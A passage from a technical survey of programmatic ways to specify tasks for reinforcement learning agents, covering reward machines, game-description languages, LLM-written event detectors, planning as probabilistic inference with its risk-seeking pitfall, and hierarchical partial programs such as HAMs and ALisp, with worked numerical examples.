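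The paper compares hand-picked reward amounts with learned ones in *KeyCorridor*. With an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked amounts, the agent learned nothing in five million steps. It learned somewhat when the machine had counters and the same amounts, and did better when two of the eight amounts were changed, but the learned amounts worked best.

Tighter constraints did not always help. In *KeyCorridor*, the method failed without constraints, but it learned slightly faster when Zhou and Li fixed only the signs of the holes than when they also related the holes to one another. The stricter constraints had apparently excluded some good values. In their 2021 experiments on the same task, however, the signs-only version was less stable, so it is unclear how tightly a designer should constrain the holes.

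### Programs for games that people invent

Grid tasks have few events, and the experimenters choose them. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs can express goals that ordinary people make up. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invented single-player games with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a small language derived from PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

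A game in this language has up to four parts. The *preferences* describe what the player should do, and the *scoring* rules turn the number of times the player did it into points. These two parts are mandatory. An optional *setup* arranges the room, and an optional *terminal* condition ends the game. Inside a preference, "once" requires something to be true at one moment, while "hold" requires it to stay true over a stretch of time. Throwing a ball into a bin takes three such conditions in sequence:

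- once: the player holds the ball;
- hold: the ball is moving and the player is not holding it;
- once: the ball is in the bin.

An interpreter turns each program into a state machine, reads a recording of someone playing, and returns the score. The program does the same job as a reward machine, but it can express scoring rules that would be tedious to draw as an automaton.

Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures among the "once" and "hold" conditions in people's games, ignoring which objects the conditions referred to. The five most common structures made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. A language with a fixed set of goals would therefore cover much of what people ask for but miss many of the details that make their games distinctive.

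The researchers then built a model that generates new games. It scores a program with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the depth of its syntax tree and whether its parts refer to one another. It learns the weights by comparing each human game with 1,024 damaged copies, in which a random piece of the program has been replaced with one generated from the grammar. An evolutionary search starts from random programs rather than the human games, and modifies and recombines them. It sorts the programs into 2,000 categories, based mainly on the kinds of activity they contain, and keeps the highest-scoring program in each.

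Half of the resulting 2,000 programs scored above the median human game. The model itself assigned these scores, so 100 people also rated a selection of 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same categories ("matched") and 30 generated games from categories without any human game ("unmatched"). The table shows estimated differences with their standard errors, on the underlying scale of a statistical model fitted to the five-point ratings.

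| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27 |
| Understandable | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |

None of the differences between human and matched games was statistically significant. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.7 in how human-like they seem, and raters often disagreed. The unmatched games did clearly worse on the first three ratings, even though the researchers had excluded the ten with the lowest scores. Their individual parts often made sense but did not form a coherent game. Only 47 of the 2,000 categories contain a human game, so most of the model's output belongs to the weaker group.

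Davidson and colleagues examined what a reward language can express. They did not train an agent to play the games, so whether a learner could make progress on such rewards remains open. They also acknowledge that some goals, such as wanting to do well in school, don't fit the format.

### Rewards built from detected patterns

Someone still has to write the test for a condition such as "the ball is in the bin". In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) use a language model to write such tests. For each label, such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound", the model proposes and revises small programs that detect the pattern in a recorded simulation, as part of an evolutionary search. These detectors become the vocabulary of a reward language, and a language model translates a goal stated in English into a reward program that uses this vocabulary.

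The language has a few main constructs. PATTERN is true if an event occurs, optionally with particular objects, and AFTER requires one event to follow another. NOT excludes an event, COUNT counts occurrences, and NEARBY_AT tests whether an object is near a point at a given time. For the pool goal "Pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion", Memery and Subr give a program with five clauses:

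| Construct | Condition |
|---|---|
| PATTERN | the cue ball curves around the black ball |
| AFTER | the cue ball then hits the 9-ball |
| NOT | there is no cushion rebound |
| PATTERN | the 9-ball goes into the lower-left pocket |
| NEARBY_AT | the cue ball ends near a chosen point |

The program includes requirements for the curve around the black ball and the final position of the cue ball, neither of which is in the English goal. According to a comment in the code, the 9-ball must not touch a cushion, but the clause doesn't specify a ball, so it forbids a rebound by any of them. A reader can find these differences in a few lines of code, which would be much harder with a neural network reward.

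They also affect the reward. The program gives partial credit by averaging the scores of its clauses, with a graded score for the distance in NEARBY_AT. A straight shot that pots the 9-ball without touching a cushion does exactly what the sentence asks, but it fails the first two clauses and earns at most 0.6. A shot that curves around the black ball, hits the 9-ball, avoids the cushions and leaves the cue ball in the right place earns 0.8, even if the 9-ball never goes in. The program has no holes to adjust, because the averaging rule gives every clause the same weight.

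Memery and Subr tested ten English goals on 100 pool scenes and checked success with separate, hand-written code. Reward programs that gave partial credit led to more successful shots than rewards of 1 or 0, regardless of the number of shots tried in simulation. The experiment searched for shots with simulated annealing, which tries many variations of a single shot, and did not train a policy. The results therefore show that partial credit helps a search for one good action, but its effect on learning a long sequence of actions remains untested.

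The detectors add another source of error. The search favours detectors whose output differs when the recorded motions differ, and no one labels the correct answers. Some candidates reported a rolling ball at every time step, and others used arbitrary speed thresholds. Memery and Subr warn that a high score does not guarantee a physically valid detector. A library also works only in the environment it was learned for.

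All these programs need access to facts such as which object the agent is holding or where a ball came to rest. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards that track progress during a task, describes programmatic rewards as precise and interpretable but best suited to simulators and instrumented environments. In open-ended physical settings, a robot often has to infer these facts from noisy or incomplete observations.

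## Probabilistic programs as task definitions

A reward program scores a run after it has happened, while a probabilistic program also describes how runs come about. It is an ordinary program that can also make random draws and impose conditions on the results. Each execution produces one possible run, so the program defines a probability distribution over runs. A condition such as "the agent reached the goal" narrows the distribution to the runs that satisfy it. Scenic, a language for generating training scenes, supports both random draws and conditions.

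For the key-and-door grid, the user could write:

```
state := start
repeat 40 times:
    action := one of the seven actions, at random
    state  := step(state, action)
condition: the agent is at the goal
return the list of actions
```

The function "step" simulates the environment and leaves a finished run unchanged. The simulated agent acts at random, and the user writes neither a reward nor a policy. An inference algorithm works out which actions the agent probably took, given that it succeeded. Most random runs fail, and the condition removes them, leaving only runs in which the agent fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the goal. This approach is called planning as inference.

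Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues introduced Church, a general-purpose language for probabilistic programs, in 2008. Goodman's *The Principles and Practice of Probabilistic Programming* points out that a language with random recursion can define conditioning as an ordinary function, though it usually looks like a special operation on a model. The function runs the program, returns the result if the condition holds, and otherwise calls itself. Continuous values complicate this, because a random draw almost never equals a specified number.

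### From successful runs to a policy

The idea is older than Church. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches the goal within a given number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The user has to fix the length of the run in advance, and the most probable sequence of actions doesn't maximise the expected return. For example, a fixed sequence can't react when an action doesn't have its intended effect.

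Using only the first action doesn't solve the problem, because the simulated agent still acts at random afterwards. Suppose it first chooses between two rooms. In the left room, the exit opens half the time whatever the agent does. In the right room, only one of four levers opens the exit, and it always works. A random agent escapes the left room with probability 0.5 and the right room with probability 0.25, so conditioning on escape puts two thirds of the probability on the left room. An agent that knew which lever works would choose the right room, because it would always escape.

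Toussaint and Storkey therefore repeat the inference. After each round, the policy switches in every state to the action most likely to succeed. In the example, the policy selects the left room after the first round, but it also now pulls the working lever whenever it is in the right room. In the second round, the right room therefore always leads to an exit, so the policy switches to it.

They remove the fixed length by drawing it at random. A run has length T with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ and can earn a reward only at its last step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and act as probabilities of a success signal. The overall probability of success is then

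$$\sum_{T}(1-\gamma)\gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}[r_T] = (1-\gamma)\,J(\pi),$$

so the policy most likely to produce the signal also has the highest expected discounted return.

With exact inference, this method amounts to policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In a 100 × 100 maze with unreliable moves, it evaluated the transition probabilities fewer times than ordinary policy iteration or value iteration. Toussaint and Storkey attribute the saving to a forward pass from the known starting state, which lets the planner skip irrelevant calculations. They acknowledge that the other algorithms could use a similar pass. All three require known transition probabilities, so the experiment tests planning rather than learning.

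### Rewards as evidence

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents a different way to turn rewards into probabilities, which many reinforcement learning algorithms share. Each step gets a yes-or-no optimality variable $O_t$, with

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t)).$$

The planner then conditions on $O_t = 1$ at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that all its optimality variables equal 1. The product of the exponentials is the exponential of the sum, which gives

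$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{r(s_t,a_t)} \;=\; p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the run when the agent acts at random. Zhou and Li use the same distribution to fill the holes in their reward sketches. They infer the reward from the expert's behaviour, which reverses the planning problem of inferring behaviour from a known reward.

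A positive reward would make $p(O_t = 1)$ larger than 1. The user can avoid this by subtracting the largest possible reward from the reward at every step, which doesn't change the relative weights of runs of equal length. Alternatively, the program can multiply the weight of a run by $\exp(r)$ without treating that number as a probability. Many probabilistic languages have a statement for this, often called "factor".

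If every action has a certain outcome, Levine shows that conditioning produces the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

with α = 1. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so the agent receives a bonus for keeping its options open. This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Dividing all rewards by a temperature α before taking the exponential gives the general formula. As α approaches 0, the bonus disappears and the usual objective returns.

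### Luck treated as a choice

The exponential causes trouble when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action pays 0, while a risky one pays +2 or −4 with equal chance, an average of −1. The program chooses between them with equal probability and conditions on optimality:

| Run | Prior probability | exp(reward) | Product | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, pays 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 21.3% |
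| risky, pays +2 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 78.5% |
| risky, pays −4 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.2% |

Conditioning puts about 79% of the probability on the risky action, even though that action loses 1 on average. Among the risky runs, it raises the probability of the good outcome from 50% to 99.8%. The agent can choose its action but not the outcome, yet conditioning adjusts the probabilities of both to make the run look optimal. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can influence the environment's dynamics, with a penalty for moving them away from the true dynamics.

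The error comes from averaging exponentials, which lets one very good outcome outweigh many bad ones. Toussaint and Storkey's conversion avoids it because its probabilities increase linearly with reward. If rewards of −4, 0 and +2 become probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1, the risky action succeeds with probability 1/2 and the safe one with probability 2/3, so inference favours the safe one.

Levine's repair is to fix the dynamics. Among the policies the agent could follow, the algorithm looks for the one whose runs come closest to the conditioned distribution, while every outcome keeps its true probability. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution with the nearest member of a simpler family. In the calculation, the value of a risky step changes from

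$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \quad\text{to}\quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The risky action now has value −1 and the safe one 0, so the policy chooses the risky action with probability $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 27%. The remaining 27% is due to the entropy bonus. Always choosing the safe action scores 0, while the mixed policy scores −0.27 in reward plus 0.58 in entropy.

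Lowering the temperature reduces this remainder, but without the repair it makes the original error worse:

| Temperature α | Risky action, plain conditioning | Risky action, fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 96.5% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Alternatively, the user can compute the average inside the program, before the exponential:

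```
action  := safe or risky, with equal chance
average := expected reward of that action
factor exp(average)
return the action
```

This also gives 27%. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, introduces agents through one-shot decisions, expected utility and this kind of choice, called softmax. The drawback is that each decision now includes a calculation about the future, which may include further decisions. If the program samples ten outcomes after each of six decisions and never reuses a result, it simulates a million endings for a single plan.

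### When success is rare

Inference can require a lot of computation even without nested calculations. Suppose the agent can solve the key-and-door task only by taking twelve particular actions in order. A random agent does so about once in 14 billion (7¹²) attempts, so a program that retries until it succeeds would need that many runs on average.

If the environment is small and fully known, the planner can instead work backwards from the last step. At each step, Levine's algorithm computes the probability that the rest of the run is optimal for each state and action. A grid with 50 free squares, four directions, and a yes or no each for the key and the door has at most 800 states. With seven actions and 40 steps, the table has at most 224,000 entries, compared with about 6 × 10³³ possible action sequences. The table is impractical when the state has many continuous variables, or when the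 agent can't see the whole state and has to decide from everything it has observed so far.

*Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2015) narrows the policy search by having the user write the agent's strategy as a program with a few random parameters. One test is the Canadian traveller problem, in which an agent has to cross a road network after bad weather has closed some roads, and finds out which ones only when it reaches a junction. The program explores one road at a time and turns back at dead ends. Each road has a random preference value, and the agent takes the available road with the highest value. The reward, given in a "factor" statement, is minus the distance travelled.

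Learning adjusts the distributions from which the program draws these preferences:

1. Run the program 1,000 times with fresh weather and preferences.
2. Compare the reward of each run with a baseline close to the typical reward.
3. Make the preference values from the better runs more likely and those from the worse runs less likely.
4. Repeat with the new distributions.

The learner updates its preference for a road only from runs that used it, so different runs can make different random draws. The method is called "black-box" because it requires no knowledge of the code between the draws. It is equivalent to a version of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm for improving policies from sampled rewards.

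The experiments covered three tasks:

| Task | Strategy written by hand | Learned part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian traveller, 20 and 50 junctions | explore roads, turn back at dead ends | a preference for each road | about the same distance as a heuristic that is close to optimal |
| RockSample, a rover that collects good rocks | visit rocks from left to right | which rocks to visit | sensible routes |
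| Guess Who, with 10% wrong answers | rate questions by the current beliefs about the hidden face | weights for the ratings | clearly better than random questions or looking one question ahead |

In the game *Guess Who*, a compact strategy leaves far fewer values to learn. The player chooses among 19 questions to identify one of 24 faces. Even if every answer were only yes or no, ten questions would allow (19 × 2)¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁵, different histories. The strategy instead needs one weight for each pair of question and face, 456 in total. Learning converged consistently in runs of more than 100 updates, or over 100,000 simulated games. The result also depends on the hand-written strategy. For example, a rover that must move from left to right can't learn that turning back would be better.

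The method avoids the error with lucky outcomes because, as in Levine's repair, learning changes only the policy's parameters and leaves the weather random. Van de Meent and colleagues obscure this by describing maximising the average reward as equivalent to maximising the average of exp(reward). The two goals favour different choices in the earlier gamble, where always taking the risk gives a higher average exp(reward) than always playing safe (3.70 against 1) but a lower average reward (−1 against 0). Their derivation shows only that each update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward, which is enough for the algorithm.

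### Environments the agent doesn't know

Levine's method of fixing the dynamics still leaves out the value of information. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) demonstrates this with a problem in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. All other actions give slightly less than 1. If there are many rounds, the agent should try action 2 immediately, because it loses only 3 compared with action 1 in the bad case but gains 1 in every round from then on in the good case.

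An entropy-regularised agent that uses average estimates values action 2 at 0, less than any other action. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it picks action 2 about once in 270 rounds. At a temperature of 0.1, this falls to about once in two million. The optimality variables don't correct this because their probabilities don't represent how likely an action is to be the best one, which in this problem is 50% for action 2 from the start.

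O'Donoghue and colleagues compare algorithms by regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knows the environment:

| Algorithm | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning (entropy-regularised) | grows with the number of actions |

Thompson sampling samples an environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. K-learning is closer to the optimality-variable method because it averages exponentials, as in the faulty calculation for the gamble, but only over the agent's uncertainty about the environment. This averaging makes the agent optimistic about action 2, which is reasonable because a single trial reveals whether the action is good, while the gamble's outcome remains random however often the agent takes it. In this example, K-learning tries action 2 with about 94%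 probability in the first round.

A second test, *DeepSea*, is a grid in which the agent has to move right at every step to find the only positive reward, and each move right carries a small penalty. A random agent succeeds once in 2ᴺ runs on an N × N grid, or about once in a million for N = 20. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, both with tables and with neural networks, while soft Q-learning did not.

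O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that entropy-regularised methods can work extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. In principle, a probabilistic program could also handle exploration exactly, by drawing the unknown environment at random and simulating everything the agent might observe, learn and do in it. But the tree of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this is feasible only for very simple problems.

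### Expected rewards from the program text

When a program includes the agent's strategy, the agent's expected reward can sometimes be computed without running the program. *Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) adds a "reward" statement to a small probabilistic language and computes the expected total reward with weakest pre-expectations. The calculation works backward through the program. At each statement, it takes the expected reward of everything that comes afterwards and returns the expected reward from that statement on.

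| Statement | Expected reward from here on |
|---|---|
| x := a | X, with a in place of x |
| reward a | a + X |
| S₁; S₂ | apply the rule for S₂, then the rule for S₁ |
| S₁ with probability p, otherwise S₂ | p × (value of S₁) + (1 − p) × (value of S₂) |
| if b then S₁, otherwise S₂ | value of the branch that b selects |
| while b do S | smallest solution of an equation for one pass through the loop |

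Their main example is a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes one second, which counts as a reward of 1, and succeeds half the time:

```
done := false
while not done:
    reward 1
    with probability 1/2: done := true
```

Nothing follows the loop, so X = 0. Let v be the expected reward from the start of the loop while "done" is false. After a call, the loop ends with probability 1/2 and is worth nothing more, or it starts again and is worth v. The reward statement adds 1, which gives

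$$v = 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12 v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 2.$$

Infinity also solves this equation, which is why the rule specifies the smallest solution. Starting from 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The first line of the program sets "done" to false, so the whole program has an expected reward of 2.

The position of the reward statement affects the total reward. If the program counted the calls in a variable and gave the total as a reward at the end, a loop that never ended would earn 0. With the reward statement inside the loop, the total reward is infinite, which is correct for a measure of running time.

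Schröer and Katoen's main contribution is a way to transform a program so that the same rules can be used to calculate quantities other than its expected reward. A new variable τ, which starts at 0, stores the total reward so far. The transformed program begins with "reward f(0)", and each "reward a" becomes "reward f(τ + a) − f(τ)". These rewards add up to f(total), so the transformed program's expected reward is the average of f(total). For $f(x) = x^2$, the reward in the web-server loop becomes 2τ + 1 and the expected reward is 6. The variance of the original total is therefore 6 − 2² = 2. A second version of the server spends half a second setting up a cache and then succeeds in two thirds of its calls. It also takes 2 seconds on average, but its variance is 0.75.

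The gamble fits this framework once we add 4 to each payment, because the calculus allows only non-negative rewards. The expected reward is then 4 for the safe action and ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 for the risky one, so the safe action is correctly valued higher. With $f(x) = e^x$, the values become 54.6 for the safe action and 202.2 for the risky one, and dividing 202.2 by their sum gives the earlier 79%. The choice of f makes explicit whether the user wants the average reward or the quantity that overvalues luck.

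These rules evaluate a strategy but don't find one. Schröer and Katoen leave transforming programs with open decisions to future work. Loops can also require human help, because no algorithm can determine the expected reward of every program. To get an upper bound, the user proposes a formula for the loop's value and the verification tool Caesar checks it. In the web-server example, the proposal "2 while not done, otherwise 0" passes because 1 + ½ × 2 is no larger than 2.

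## Partial programs that leave some choices to the learner

A partial program describes the agent's behaviour but leaves some decisions open at marked choice points. A learning algorithm or a planner makes these decisions, using rewards from the environment or from a separate specification. The programmer writes the obvious parts of a strategy and doesn't have to guess the rest.

Suppose a map of corridors has 60 cells and the agent can move in four directions. A deterministic policy picks one direction per cell, so there are 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible policies. If a program walks the agent along each corridor and lets the learner choose only at the six junctions, 4⁶ = 4,096 policies remain. A learner never tries every policy, so the practical benefit is far smaller than the drop in the number of policies. A table with one value per cell and direction has 240 entries, while a table that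 covers only the junctions has 24. Rewards also influence distant decisions sooner, because each update passes value back from one junction to the previous one, whereas an ordinary learner passes it back one cell at a time.

### Machines that call machines

Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, write partial programs as hierarchical abstract machines (HAMs), which are finite automata that can run one another as subroutines. A machine has states of four types:

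| State type | Effect | Example from a machine for walking down a hallway |
|---|---|---|
| action | executes an action in the environment | move one cell east |
| call | runs another machine | run the wall-following machine |
| choice | leaves the next machine state open | follow the wall or back off |
| stop | returns control to the calling machine | the hallway has ended |

The programmer puts a choice state wherever they don't know which action is right, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which presents a competing framework.

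Parr and Russell's test environment is a maze with about 3,600 states and obstacles in its hallways. Their program has three levels. The top machine chooses a compass direction and regains control when the agent reaches the next corner or intersection. The middle level has one machine per direction, which moves the agent along the hallway and chooses among four strategies at each obstacle, two that follow the wall and two that back away. The lowest level turns these strategies into single moves. Wall-following fails at obstacles that are concave in the direction of travel, while backing away always works but can waste time. The programmer can write both manoeuvres without knowing which one suits which obstacle.

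Running the program in the environment produces a new MDP whose states are pairs (s, m) of an environment state s and a machine state m. In an action state, both parts change and the agent receives the environment's reward. In a choice state, only m changes and the reward is zero. Parr and Russell require a separate copy of a machine for each place that calls it and forbid circular calls, so m always determines where control returns.

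If the machine part of a pair is not a choice state, the program permits only one continuation, so the pair can be removed. Removing all such pairs leaves a semi-Markov decision process that jumps from one choice point to the next, with steps that can take different amounts of time. Parr and Russell prove that the optimal policy for this process is the best policy for the original environment among those the program allows.

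A choice point pairs a machine state with an environment state, so one junction can count more than once. If the program on the 60-cell map records whether the agent has inspected room A, the six junctions become twelve choice points, leaving 4¹² (about 17 million) policies. The benefit is that the machine state gives the agent a memory, as the automaton state does in a reward machine.

### Learning from one choice to the next

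Parr and Russell's learning algorithm, HAMQ-learning, never builds the reduced process explicitly and doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It stores a value Q([s, m], a) for each option a at each choice point. After a choice, it keeps two running totals, the discounted reward $r_c$, which starts at 0, and the discount $\gamma_c$, which starts at 1. Each environment step with reward r changes them to

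$$r_c \leftarrow r_c + \gamma_c\, r, \qquad \gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma\,\gamma_c .$$

When the agent reaches the next choice point [s′, m′], the algorithm updates the value of the earlier choice and resets both totals:

$$Q([s,m],a) \leftarrow Q([s,m],a) + \alpha\big(r_c + \gamma_c \max_{a'} Q([s',m'],a') - Q([s,m],a)\big).$$

Suppose a corridor takes three steps, each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 0.9, and the best option at the next junction has a value of 10. Then $r_c$ = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and $\gamma_c$ = 0.729, so the update moves the old value towards −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. In a finite environment, the values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 if the agent explores enough and the learning rate α shrinks suitably.

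In the maze, each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise sent the agent sideways. The only reward was 5 at the goal, with γ = 0.999. Parr and Russell tested planning with a known model as well as learning without one:

| Method | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration, known model | 4,544 seconds | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the reduced process |
| Q-learning, average of 10 runs | 9,000,000 steps | 270,000 steps to reach the same level |

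Ordinary Q-learning still had not caught up with the final HAMQ-learning policy after 20 million steps. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speedup comes from the knowledge in the program. They also note that standard techniques could improve Q-learning's result, but would work for HAMQ-learning too. The program used two simulated sonars, one for obstacles in neighbouring cells and one for intersections and hallway ends, so it could also exclude directions that led straight into a wall.

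Learning with deep hierarchies wastes some experience. After the top machine chooses "east", the hallway machine may have to choose a strategy before the agent moves. No time passes and the agent receives no reward between the two choices, so $r_c$ = 0 and $\gamma_c$ = 1, and the value of "east" exactly equals the value of the best strategy. The learner can copy this value instead of learning it through gradual updates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) proposes an algorithm that finds such internal transitions automatically.

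### The best policy that the program allows

Let Π(H) be the set of policies consistent with a partial program H. The learner looks for

$$\pi_H = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi(H)} J(\pi),$$

which researchers call the hierarchically optimal policy. If the overall best policy π* lies outside Π(H), then J(π_H) may be lower than J(π*), and further training cannot close the gap.

An experiment in Andre and Russell's *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* illustrates both sides of this definition. A simulated robot delivers mail in a building and collects occasional rewards at four patrol points. It also has to recharge its battery, clean its camera lens, and decide when speed is worth the risk of a collision. Andre and Russell wrote the program assuming that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver. With the rewards they had chosen, however, the best behaviour was to wait in the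 mail room, because patrolling delayed the next delivery.

The robot learned to wait anyway. The program called a navigation subroutine with a patrol point as its destination but left the route open, and the learner chose routes that kept the robot in the mail room. Calling the subroutine "navigate" did not restrict the robot beyond the actions the subroutine permitted. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent loitering, the robot patrolled as they had intended but received less reward. They suggest a debugging cycle in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and then adjusts the program. The looser version was useful here because it revealed that the designers' assumption was wrong. If they had run only the tighter version, the learning curve would have levelled off with no sign that a better policy existed.

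The same work by Andre and Russell extends the machine language with parameters, memory variables, and interrupts that suspend a subroutine and later resume it. In plain HAMs, the programmer has to write "cross the room" separately for each direction and insert "clean the lens if it is dirty" after every state of every machine. For the delivery robot, the extended language needs 9 machines, compared with 63 in the plain one. Behaviour trees instead handle interruptions by rechecking conditions as they run.

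These additions make programs shorter, but equivalent programs in the two languages leave the same choice points, and the learner learns equally fast with either. The delivery program reduces 38,400 environment states to 7,816 choice points. The number of values to learn falls by a larger factor, from 307,200 to 15,800, because a typical choice point offers about two options while the robot has eight basic actions.

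### ALisp and the three parts of a value

ALisp adds choices to Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, so a partial program can use recursion and arbitrary data structures. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how a learner can exploit the structure of such programs. Russell (2012), in *Life*, a talk on hierarchical behaviour, explains ALisp with a strategy game in which a peasant gathers wood and gold. Every step has a small cost, and each delivery to the base earns a reward. In simplified notation, the program is:

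```
top:           repeat: choose gather-wood or gather-gold
gather-wood:   choose a forest; call navigate(forest); get wood;
               call navigate(base); drop off
gather-gold:   choose a mine; call navigate(mine); get gold;
               call navigate(base); drop off
navigate(d):   until at d: choose north, south, east, west or wait
```

In ALisp, "choose" statements mark the choice points, and "call" statements run subroutines. A loop that chooses among all basic actions at every step is also a valid ALisp program, and it leaves the whole problem to the learner.

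While the peasant walks to forest 2, the program's state includes that destination. Russell points out that the destination isn't part of the game world. But it makes choosing a move simpler, since moving towards the destination is usually right, and "distance to the destination" has no meaning without one.

The call structure also divides each value into three parts. Let ω be the joint state of the game and the program. Ignoring discounting, the value of option a is

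$$Q(\omega,a) = Q_r(\omega,a) + Q_c(\omega,a) + Q_e(\omega,a).$$

$Q_r$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs, $Q_c$ the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and $Q_e$ the reward after that. For one step of "navigate", $Q_r$ is the penalty for that step and $Q_c$ the penalty for the remaining walk. Both depend only on the peasant's position, the destination and the move. The stores of wood and gold affect the later rewards in $Q_e$. But "navigate" always ends at the same destination, so $Q_e$ is the same for all five moves and the learner can ignore it when choosing a move.

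Suppose a map has 100 cells and four destinations, and the stores of wood and gold each range from 0 to 10. A single table for the navigation choices needs 100 × 4 × 11 × 11 × 5 = 242,000 entries. With the split, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ need 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 entries each. What the learner discovers about walking to forest 2 when the stores are empty also applies when they are nearly full.

Subroutines that can end in several places are harder to handle. Suppose a room has two doors, one 3 steps away and the other 5. The agent's next job takes 10 more steps from the near door but only 4 from the far one. A learner that drops $Q_e$ picks the near door and needs 13 steps in total, while the far door would take 9. The MAXQ framework uses this weaker standard, called recursive optimality, in which each subroutine is optimal for its own rewards. Andre and Russell's method for ALisp ignores irrelevant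 variables and still reaches the hierarchically optimal policy. On two versions of a standard taxi task, they report that it learned better policies faster and that skills transferred from one version to the other.

Storing $Q_e$ can take a lot of memory because it covers all later rewards and may depend on distant parts of the world. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) reduces this burden by computing $Q_e$ from values higher up in the hierarchy. The calling routine passes down a value for each possible end state, such as −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one, and the subroutine adds its own negative rewards. These end values depend only on variables that the subroutine can change and that affect the caller's later rewards. Robust subtask learning for racing cars also assigns values to end states, but it assumes the worst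 possible next subtask, whereas here the program determines what comes next.

### Several threads at once

A strategy game usually has many peasants. If each can be in any of L places and carry wood, gold or nothing, n peasants have at least (3L)ⁿ joint states. If each has seven basic actions, they have 7ⁿ joint actions per step, which is almost five trillion for 15 peasants.

*Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduces Concurrent ALisp, in which a partial program can run several threads at once. The peasant program's gathering and navigation routines stay the same, and only its top routine has to change, so that it starts a new gathering thread for each idle peasant. When several threads reach choice points together, the agent makes a joint choice. For example, it might send peasant 1 east and peasant 3 to forest 2 while peasant 2 is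 dropping off gold.

Sharing one reward among all threads makes learning slow. If peasant 1 delivers gold while peasant 2 stands still, the delivery raises the estimated value of standing still. Russell describes learning with many peasants under these conditions as hopelessly slow. The remedy is to divide the reward, so that thread j receives only the rewards for peasant j's own deliveries and collisions. The value of a joint choice u is then

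$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_1(\omega,u) + \dots + Q_n(\omega,u),$$

where $Q_j$ is the reward that thread j can expect if the whole group makes choice u and then follows the current policy. The agent picks the u with the largest sum. Peasant 1 will therefore step aside at a cost of 1 if this spares peasant 2 a collision that costs 10.

Each $Q_j$ has to account for what the group will do next. If each were calculated as though later choices would suit peasant j, every value would depend on the other peasants making way, and the sum would be too high. The threads therefore learn with a version of SARSA, which updates each value using the choice the agent actually made next.

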